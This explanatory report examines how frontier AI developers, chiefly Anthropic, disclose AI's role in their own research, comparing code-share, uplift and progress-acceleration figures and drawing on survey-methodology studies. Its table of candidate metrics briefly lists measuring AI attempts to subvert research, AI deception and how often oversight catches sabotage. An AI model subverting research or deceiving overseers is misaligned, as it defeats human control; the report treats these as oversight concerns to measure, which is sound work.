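# Designing Reliable Self-Disclosure of AI Use Inside Frontier AI Development

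## What AI developers report about AI in their own research

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now use those models for much of the work of building the next ones. Outsiders cannot see how much, because the code, experiments and staff are inside the company, as are some of the models, which researchers often use before the public can. Regulators, investors and outside evaluators therefore rely on self-disclosure, meaning a developer's own statements about its conduct. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) called the supply of such information "patchy, voluntary" in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

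In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published at least five figures about AI in its own work. It reported that research staff produce four times as much with AI, that engineers merge eight times as much code, that Claude writes more than 80% of the code, that Claude writes 90% of the code, and that research goes faster, but less than twice as fast. All five could be true at once because each measures something different. What a figure means depends on the item behind it, which is a single question with its definitions and answer options. Designing disclosure mostly means writing good items, choosing who answers them and arranging for someone to check the answers.

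### The work, and AI's part in it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research and development (AI R&D) into four activities. Researchers think of ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas. Toner and colleagues sort the same work by job: research scientists form hypotheses and allocate computing power, while research engineers write and debug code and build the environments in which models train. Chan and colleagues count safety and security research as AI R&D, whereas Toner and colleagues count only work that improves capabilities, though they also include the design of better hardware. A company with a large safety team would therefore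 report different totals for AI R&D under the two definitions.

AI contributes most to engineering. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its shared codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude also runs well-specified experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

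AI's contribution to research ideas is harder to judge. In one project, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic still reported large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue.

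In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that public models were improving rapidly at the abilities that matter for AI R&D, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Tests of public models don't show how much a company gains from using AI in practice, and most of the detailed evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

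### The channels of disclosure

Developers disclose their use of AI through at least seven channels, which differ in who answers and who reads.

A system card is the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model, describing its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic published its best-known figure in one. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, first asking: "What was the question? How long did people spend answering?" A later card, for Claude Opus 5.5, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The first number probably concerns a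 person's output and the second the pace of the whole enterprise, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that AI had become less useful.

Risk reports cover all of a developer's models as of a certain date, whether or not any of them is new. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report every three to six months. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), it said that research was going faster but not twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted another admission in the report, that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability. As evaluations stop being informative, risk reports have to rely more on statements about actual AI use.

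Developers often take the numbers in the other channels from staff surveys, which they also publish separately. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. These surveys can be weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected to its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative.

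Developers report some of their AI use to investors in securities filings. Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the American public, became public in October 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline, "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", from the code share in the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered it more important that the filing disclosed a core business plan of having AI improve AI. Executives' statements are less precise. Chan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on strong engineers who are "handing over almost all their coding to AI", and cite Alphabet for the figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google.

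Disclosure to evaluators is the most thorough kind because evaluators can ask follow-up questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a list of the questions in Anthropic's staff survey and on details of the company's follow-up with participants. For a longer study in the autumn, METR spent 11 weeks on internal performance, computing and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The public saw less than METR did. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Some qualifications in the published findings were then lost in news coverage. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined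 tasks, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic "is developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly".

The last channel is legally required reporting, which so far provides little information about how developers use AI in their own research. California's SB 53 is an early transparency law for frontier developers, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for it. Toner and colleagues looked at the mandates in force in January 2026 and found none that focused on the automation of AI R&D.

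### Why the answers matter

Toner and colleagues worry that AI research could accelerate enormously inside companies, with few outward signs until the resulting systems reach the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues raise the more immediate questions of whether human review is keeping pace with AI output and whether governments should require a minimum level of human involvement. Developers have begun to tie their own safety commitments to the answers.

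The clearest instance is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July 2026 contains a threshold for automated R&D, which Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. One is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

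- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Extended means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to other factors such as more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that if the trend continues, still greater acceleration seems likely.

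A footnote defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, so the "effective scaleup", the product of the two, is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed must also reach 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which equals three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses, with wide uncertainty, that doubling the rate may take something like a tenfold gain in researchers' labour.

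The words "observe or expect" matter for anyone writing a question about this threshold, because a company can meet it on a forecast, before it has measured any doubling. Two developers with identical records could truthfully give opposite answers because one is more optimistic about its next model. In the S-1, as Cotra quotes it, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is odd wording given that expecting a doubling is enough to meet it. Whether Anthropic had already met the threshold is in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls that plausible for the models of mid-July. A model past the threshold counts as "highly capable", and if Anthropic then publishes a significantly redacted risk report, it must put the report through a full external review.

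### Four steps to an answer

In the 1980s, the psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out what is now survey researchers' standard account of how people answer questions. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement from it, and reports an answer. Each step can fail separately, and the remedies differ. Clearer wording, for example, won't help a respondent who has no records to consult.

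The first source of error is misunderstanding the question. Anthropic's March poll covered output only on the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on without AI. A respondent who overlooks that restriction will also count work that nobody would have started without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The poll's definition excludes a project like that, which would dominate the answer of a respondent who counted it. Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about subtleties in the definition.

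People sometimes lack the information they need to report how much AI helps them. They have to remember working without it, and those memories are getting old and come from different tasks. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had last written code themselves about five months earlier. Anthropic's system for attributing lines of code to Claude also has gaps, which is one reason the company considers its 80% figure conservative.

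Even engineers who understand the question and remember their work well can miscalculate how much AI speeds them up. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week writing code and half deciding what to build, and AI makes the writing ten times faster but doesn't speed up the deciding. The old week's work now takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of a week, a speedup of about 1.8. The engineer might instead say 5.5 by averaging the speedups of the two halves, or ten by considering only the coding. Anthropic saw the same effect across the organisation when Claude was writing so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic also cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate what they gain from AI.

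In the last step, reporting, the respondent has reached a view and decides what to state. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions suggest an acceleration below two, but a reader of the public one would be more certain of this than the company was. In a company, different people also tend to handle the four steps. The missing survey response that became a negative was an error in reporting, and the person who left the question blank had no part in it.

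### Accuracy and comparability

An answer is accurate when it matches the target quantity, which is the real-world quantity the item is meant to measure. Answers are comparable when the same practice produces the same answer, whether at two companies or in two different years at one company. An item's answers can have either property without the other.

Anthropic's two figures for the share of its code written by AI show that accurate answers may not be comparable. The figure of more than 80% covers lines merged to production. The figure of 90% or more, which the company's leaders have given in public, also includes scripts and experimental code. If two companies identical to Anthropic were asked what share of their code AI writes, one could answer 80% and the other 90%. Both answers would be accurate, and a regulator who ranked the companies would learn only that they had measured the share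 against different totals. Google's figure of 50% of new code raises the same problem. Some of the gap between it and Anthropic's figures may reflect a real difference in practice, but the percentages alone don't show how much.

By contrast, the test in which Claude speeds up training code allows a fair comparison between models, because Anthropic runs it on every model it releases, with the goal and the checks fixed in advance. The result rose from 3 to 52, but Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Lines of code per engineer might also be useful for comparison, in this case between developers. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, but the counts would still rank developers correctly if they all overstated the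 gain by the same proportion. That is a large assumption, since a company whose model writes wordier code would look more productive than it is.

Comparisons over time are also fragile because developers revise their definitions. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, and the August risk report has a section on the updated threshold for AI R&D, so "not crossed" may not mean the same thing from one report to the next. The method of analysis matters as much. METR's headline estimate for Anthropic is a doubling of pace, but Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. All of these figures describe recent progress at a single company, so a disclosure item that doesn't specify the method would let a developer choose among them.

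How much each property matters depends on what the reader wants to do. An investor ranking developers, or a regulator following a trend, can tolerate an error that stays constant and is shared by all developers. Small errors matter more when a reader checks a figure against a fixed threshold. Brinsa writes that METR used figures in the private August report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. An error of 2% is enough to move that figure across the threshold.

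## What the question should measure

A regulator who asks about "the extent of AI involvement" in a developer's research could mean the share of code that AI writes, the time staff save, the extra value they produce, the pace at which models improve, or the actions AI may take without approval. These measures can differ severalfold at the same company in the same month, and one can rise while another stays the same. The easiest to count also tend to be the least related to the risks that regulators worry about.

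Developers' safety frameworks already differ in this way. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a rate of progress. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Chan and colleagues describe, the "High" level is an impact equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", which is an amount of labour. If a regulator asked both companies whether they had reached their threshold for AI R&D, the answers would not be comparable.

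### Shares of code and of work

The share of code is the number of lines AI wrote divided by all lines. Anthropic's two figures differ in which lines they count, and other counting rules can change the result much more. Suppose a developer merges 1,000,000 lines into its main codebase in a quarter, and AI wrote 900,000 of them. Of the AI's lines, 400,000 are tests or configuration files. People left 300,000 of the AI's lines unchanged.

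- If every merged line counts, the AI share is 900,000 / 1,000,000 = 90%.
- If tests and configuration don't count, it is 500,000 / 600,000 = 83%.
- If an AI line counts only when nobody edited it, it is 300,000 / 1,000,000 = 30%.

The 83% figure is correct only if none of the human-written lines are tests or configuration. If half of them are, excluding that routine code would raise the share to 500,000 / 550,000 = 91%. An analyst who removed the routine code from the numerator but not the denominator would get 50%. The 30% figure comes closest to measuring work that AI did without correction, though an unedited line may have been reviewed carefully or not at all.

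Whichever rule a developer uses, the work not credited to AI is not necessarily human work. Anthropic notes that the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include code that other software generated automatically, so people write less than the remaining fifth. Shares near 100% are also hard to interpret. When AI's share rises nine points, from 90% to 99%, the remainder shrinks to a tenth of its size.

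Code output per engineer has no such ceiling, but measuring its growth requires a starting date. In its essay, Anthropic measures its eightfold increase against 2024 in one passage and against 2021–2025 in another. Output had already begun to climb in 2025, so the two baselines can't give exactly the same multiple.

In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research eight times as much code might imply. In the simplest standard model, a researcher's output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of working time. If coding took half the time, that gives 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as much research. All the models Kwa tried gave more than 2 times as much, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the formula gives 4^0.5 = 2.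 Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

The share of work done by AI is a broader measure that covers experiments and analysis as well as code. In Redwood Research's critique of Anthropic's 4× figure, Ryan Greenblatt points out that it is unclear how to count the hours people spend learning enough about a problem to tell an AI what to do. AI can also do a large share of the work and yield only a modest gain, because the few tasks left to people may take most of the time. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that the share of work doesn't capture how AI changes what a company works on. This objection applies even more strongly to measures of speed.

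### Speed and value

Speed uplift is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it. The two would be equal if people did the same tasks either way, but when AI makes tasks faster, people start doing some that were not worth the time before.

METR illustrates the gap with an academic who uses AI to build a small website. The website takes four hours, a tenth of the working week, and would have taken 30 times as long without AI. AI makes no difference to the other nine tenths. Doing the same week's work without AI would take 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the speed uplift is 3.9×.

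The value uplift depends on what the academic would otherwise have done with the four hours. If the website is worth as much as four hours of ordinary work, the value uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0×, or no gain. If it is worth twice that, the value uplift is 1.1×. The uplift reaches 3.9× only if the website is worth 120 hours of ordinary work, in which case it would have been worth building by hand.

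The same week also has two speed uplifts. The 3.9× applies to the tasks the academic did with AI, while the uplift is 1.0× for the tasks they would have done without AI, because AI didn't help with any of those. In its March poll, Anthropic asked for something closer to the lower uplift, but METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may have given the higher one. If so, some of the 4× could come from a small part of the week. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower.

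Speed uplift can also understate AI's contribution, because AI sometimes makes possible a valuable task that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Value uplift accounts for such tasks but is harder to judge. METR defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and an engineer and a manager may disagree about that. This is also value to the company, so it can include a product feature that brings in customers but does nothing for the next model.

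Both uplifts need a stated comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people working with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is a speed uplift of 1.8× over the earlier model. The uplift over having no AI is presumably larger. Comparing two models has an advantage for later years, when few staff will remember working without AI.

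### How 349 technical workers answered

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using AI agents for coding for seven months.

There was one question on speed, about how long the respondent's tasks would have taken without AI, and three on value:

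- The first asked how many months a respondent without AI would have needed "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month".
- Another imagined that the team had to replace the respondent with people of the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and asked "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- The last asked about the fraction of the value that the respondent would have produced without AI. METR intended the answer to be roughly the reciprocal of the answer in months, so that someone who said two months should also say one half.

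The median speed uplift was 3×, while the median value uplift ranged from 1.4× to 2× depending on the wording. METR had expected speed to be higher than value and was surprised only that the gap was not larger. The differences among the value questions were harder to explain. The months and fraction questions should have given about the same result but did not. METR had also expected the number of copies to exceed the number of months, because people working in parallel lose time to coordination, but the answers did not clearly show this.

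METR used a convenience sample, recruited through GitHub, university directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. The medians therefore aren't reliable estimates of uplift at a frontier developer. The differences between wordings are better evidence, since the same people answered all the questions. A developer that asked about speed would have reported 3×, and one that asked about value could have reported 1.4×, even if their staff used AI in the same way.

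Even the value answers seem too high. METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They may have known of METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate how much time AI saves them, and either corrected for it or overcorrected. They may also do work in which AI helps less. METR weakly favors the view that its staff's answers were more accurate. It also examined the seven respondents who reported a value uplift of at least 10× on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could inspect the respondent's work, METR was confident that the respondent had overstated the gain.

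Under one wording, respondents put their value uplift at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and expected 2.5× for March 2027. A consistent bias would affect the trend less than the level, but the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

### From labour to progress

Speed and value uplift describe individuals, while serial labour acceleration describes the whole company. It is the factor by which staff would have to work faster without AI for the company to be as productive as it is now with AI. At 4×, the company would be just as productive without AI if everyone did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to grow to make up for losing AI, if the new people were as skilled and knowledgeable as the present staff. Greenblatt, who defines both, considers a given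 factor of parallel acceleration much less useful than the same factor of serial acceleration. METR's question about months is a serial measure for one person and its question about copies is a parallel one, so the similar answers suggest that many people do not distinguish serial from parallel acceleration unprompted.

Greenblatt complained that readers could not tell which of these quantities Anthropic's 4× referred to, or how firmly the company believed it. If it meant serial labour acceleration, the situation was radical, and Greenblatt would have cut a median forecast of the time until an AI automates coding from four years to about 1.3. But Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55×, and about 1.75× for research engineering alone.

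A further step leads from labour to the pace of AI progress, since faster staff still have to share the same computers for their experiments. Greenblatt estimates it with a formula:

progress in algorithms = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour speeds up 4× and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not accelerate. Overall progress is then roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

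The exponents are uncertain, and Greenblatt finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too. Repeating the calculation gives very different results.

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress at 4× labour | Overall progress at 4× labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 2.15× | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.09× | 3.7× |

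A true 4× labour acceleration would already have more than doubled Anthropic's progress under the highest exponent, but would have fallen far short of doubling it under the lowest. Even an exact labour figure from a developer therefore leaves readers with most of the uncertainty about progress.

In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a much larger uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Ten times 4× is 40×, which would speed up progress more than fivefold under Greenblatt's formula and about 2.35× even with the exponent of 0.3. So Anthropic either used a much more pessimistic model of how labour turns into progress or meant something other than serial labour acceleration by "uplift". Greenblatt suspects that the poll mostly captured an impression that doesn't clearly correspond to any of these quantities.

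Under the same formula, OpenAI's "High" level would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, even if we generously assume that giving every researcher a research engineer is worth as much as doubling everyone's speed. OpenAI would reach its threshold long before Anthropic reached one set at 2×.

Progress acceleration avoids the conversion. It is the factor by which a developer's models improve faster than in a stated earlier period, and Anthropic uses it for its threshold. Mowshowitz traces the rise in estimates for the company from at least 1.5× in one system card to about 1.7× in another, and to about 1.9× in November 2026 once internal models are included. The measure's weakness is that models can improve faster for reasons other than AI's help. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the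 time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. When Mythos Preview later came out well above trend, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*).

The size of the acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier. In Mowshowitz's account, the baseline is the whole span from March 2024 to October 2025. A baseline from before the change in April 2024 would probably make the same recent progress look like a larger acceleration.

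Running Greenblatt's formula backwards shows that the measures agree only loosely. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Under the formula, a rise to 1.72× requires a serial labour acceleration of about 3.8×, but Greenblatt's earlier guess was 1.55×, which would have produced only 1.18×. AI's help may have grown a great deal in the meantime, the exponent may be too low, or the benchmarks may favour the kinds of task at which models are improving fastest, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

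### Computing power, money and permission

A developer can report some quantities from its accounts without having to imagine what the company would be like without AI. One is how much of its computing power goes to training, experiments, serving customers and internal inference (running finished models for its own staff). If internal inference grows faster than service to customers, the company is probably relying more on AI in its research, not just getting bigger. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may categorize their computing work differently, and that a more efficient model can do the same research with less computing power.

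The capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to computing power. It should rise as AI takes over work from people. Accountants can calculate it easily, and tax rules already give R&D a standard definition. But it also changes with prices. A company that spends $60 million on computing power and $40 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If the price of computing power rises by 50%, the company pays $90 million for the same amount and its share rises to 69%, even though AI is doing no more of the work. A larger training run has the same effect.

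A list of permissions would show what AI has authority to do, which neither quantity covers. It sets out actions such as changing production code, starting a training run or releasing a model, and the human approval each requires. Two companies with the same uplift could have very different lists, and the difference matters to a regulator concerned with human control. The list's weakness is that it records policy rather than practice. Chan and colleagues note that managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests with little review.

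### The published figures, sorted

Sorting the best-known published figures by what they measure removes most of the apparent contradictions.

| Quantity | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code | 50% | Google, Alphabet's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, cited by Chan and colleagues |
| Share of merged lines | More than 80% | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Share of code, with scripts and experiments | 90% or more | Anthropic's leaders, cited by Anthropic, 2026 |
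| Merged code per engineer per day | 8× the 2024 level | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
| Output on projects staff would have had anyway | 4× (median) | Anthropic, 130 staff using Mythos Preview, March 2026 |
| Self-reported productivity | Consistent with about 2×, according to METR | Anthropic's survey for Claude Opus 4.6, fewer than 20 staff |
| Speed uplift | 3× (median) | METR, 349 technical workers, early 2026 |
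| Value uplift | 1.4–2× (medians) | METR, the same workers |
| Serial labour acceleration | About 1.55× (a guess) | Redwood Research, on Anthropic with Mythos Preview |
| Serial labour acceleration | More than 2× (modelled from code output) | Kwa, on Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Progress acceleration | About 1.9× | Mowshowitz, on Anthropic, November 2026 |

The multiples mostly shrink from code to progress, as we would expect even if every figure were accurate. Some extra code adds little, some of the time saved goes into low-value work, and labour is only one limit on progress. But the rows come from different people and months, so the differences between them don't reliably measure the drop at each step. The gap between 8× and 1.9× is also not a measure of exaggeration by Anthropic.

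### Fourteen candidate metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 metrics and rated how commercially sensitive each would be. For most of the metrics, they also suggested who might use them.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's results on tests of AI R&D skills | Low | Companies |
| 2. AI alone, people alone and both together on such tests | Low to moderate | Companies |
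| 3. How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | No particular group |
| 4. Tests for behaviour that developers did not intend, such as deception | Low to moderate | No particular group |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Low to moderate | No particular group |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low | Companies; third parties to design surveys |
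| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High | Companies; governments; third parties to design surveys |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Companies; third parties to build tracking software |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Moderate to high | Companies |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Companies; governments |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Companies; third parties, from public sources |
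| 12. Division of computing power | High | Companies; governments; third parties, from public sources |
| 13. Capital share of R&D spending | Moderate | Companies; governments |
| 14. Actions AI may take, with the approval required | Moderate to high | Companies |

Ten of the 14 concern how far AI has automated research. The other four (3, 4, 9 and 10) concern only whether people can oversee it. The two that companies could publish most comfortably, test results and staff opinions, are the least directly tied to the company's records. The four that Chan and colleagues suggest for governments are more sensitive, so their paper proposes confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect secrets and could show a trend, but nobody outside government could use them to compare developers.

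Each metric on this list still has to be turned into a specific question. For staff views (metric 6), Chan and colleagues suggest asking for the percentage speed-up on a task, the hours saved each week, whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and how much faster AI progress will go over the next six months. The answers would measure speed uplift, time saved, AI ability and expected acceleration of progress, respectively, and a company could report any of them under metric 6.

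### One headline number or a set

A single number has practical advantages. The public can follow it from year to year, an auditor can concentrate on it, and a developer can't choose the most flattering of several. It also requires people to commit to an estimate. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to state how large its senior figures, such as the co-founder Jared Kaplan, believed the serial labour acceleration was.

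In a related debate over how to pace AI development, Kaplan has since warned against relying on one number. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. The share of merged code written by AI has a similar gap, because a developer could lower it by leaving more AI-written code in scripts that never reach the main codebase.

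Chan and colleagues argue for a set of metrics because no single metric tracks automation perfectly and each can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising. They also describe a case in which almost any single figure could be misleading. AI might automate nearly everything except one human task, such as choosing research directions, which holds up the rest. Automating that last task could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

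In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposed a set of measurements for the whole industry: the share of AI R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures for each. The set sensibly separates how much AI does from how well people control it. But it leaves out uplift, so a reader would learn how much of the work AI performs and not how much difference that makes.

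The case for a set of metrics is stronger, provided that the set is small and the same for everyone. With 14 metrics, a developer can draw attention to whichever looks best, and long questionnaires tire people out, as many of METR's respondents complained. Serial labour acceleration is the best candidate for the headline metric. Unlike progress acceleration, it measures AI's contribution by definition, and unlike speed uplift, it allows for changes in what people work on. But it requires respondents to make a judgement about an imaginary company, and METR's survey suggests that a change of wording alone could move the answer from 2× to 1.4×. A developer should therefore report it as a range, and a regulator should not use it alone to decide whether the developer has crossed a threshold.

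Progress acceleration and the share of computing power that goes to internal inference would be useful to report alongside labour acceleration, because they can reveal a wrong answer. If staff report that labour has accelerated but models are improving no faster, a shortage of computing power may be limiting progress, or the staff may be mistaken. If models improve faster while reported labour acceleration stays flat, the cause may be a new training method, as in 2024. If internal inference also triples, an evaluator would have good reason to doubt the staff's answers. The list of permissions should accompany these three measures without being converted into a number, since a company with an uplift of only 1.5× might still allow AI to start a training run that nobody has approved.

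## Words that respondents misread

Suppose a form asks developers whether AI ever starts a training run "without human approval". At one company, an engineer approves a weekly computing budget, and an AI agent decides which runs to start. The company answers no because a person approved the spending. A second company with the same arrangement answers yes because nobody approved the individual runs. Both companies answer sincerely but read "approval" differently, so stiffer penalties for lying would not make their answers consistent. Whoever wrote the form may not have noticed the ambiguity.

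Survey researchers have measured how often respondents misread much simpler words, such as "furniture" and "cigarette", and it happens often enough to distort official statistics.

### Lamps, babysitters and cigarettes

In the 1990s, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad began comparing two ways of conducting a survey interview. In a strictly standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and never explains it. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or says that the interpretation is up to the respondent. This keeps interviewers from influencing the answers. In a conversational interview, the interviewer reads the same question but may then explain its intended meaning in whatever words help.

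For the laboratory experiments reported in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober took questions from US government surveys, for which the agencies publish official definitions. Respondents answered from fictional documents, so every question had a correct answer. One question asked whether the respondent had "purchased or had expenses for household furniture" in the last year. Half the cases were easy, such as a receipt for an end table. The other half fitted the definition badly, such as a receipt for a floor lamp, which the survey did not count as furniture. Respondents got nearly all the easy cases right in both standardised and conversational interviews. On the awkward cases, they were right 87% of the time in conversational interviews but 28% of the time in standardised ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

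The experimenters chose how many awkward cases to include, so the laboratory results could not show how often such cases come up in real life. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), professional interviewers therefore telephoned 227 people from a national sample and asked them about their own homes and purchases. Each person answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview was standardised for everyone, and the second was standardised for 118 people and conversational for 109.

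People changed 11% of their answers between two standardised interviews, and 22% when the second interview was conversational. The additional changes seem to have been corrections, since only 57% of the purchases listed in the standardised interviews met the official definitions, compared with 95% in the conversational ones. One respondent first said that five people lived in the home, including a sister at college. The answer changed to four when the second interviewer explained that the survey left out people away at school.

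More recent work supports the finding. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing again improved the answers and did little to make them depend on which interviewer asked. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) extends the result to opinion questions, which matters for AI R&D because an estimate of uplift is partly an opinion.

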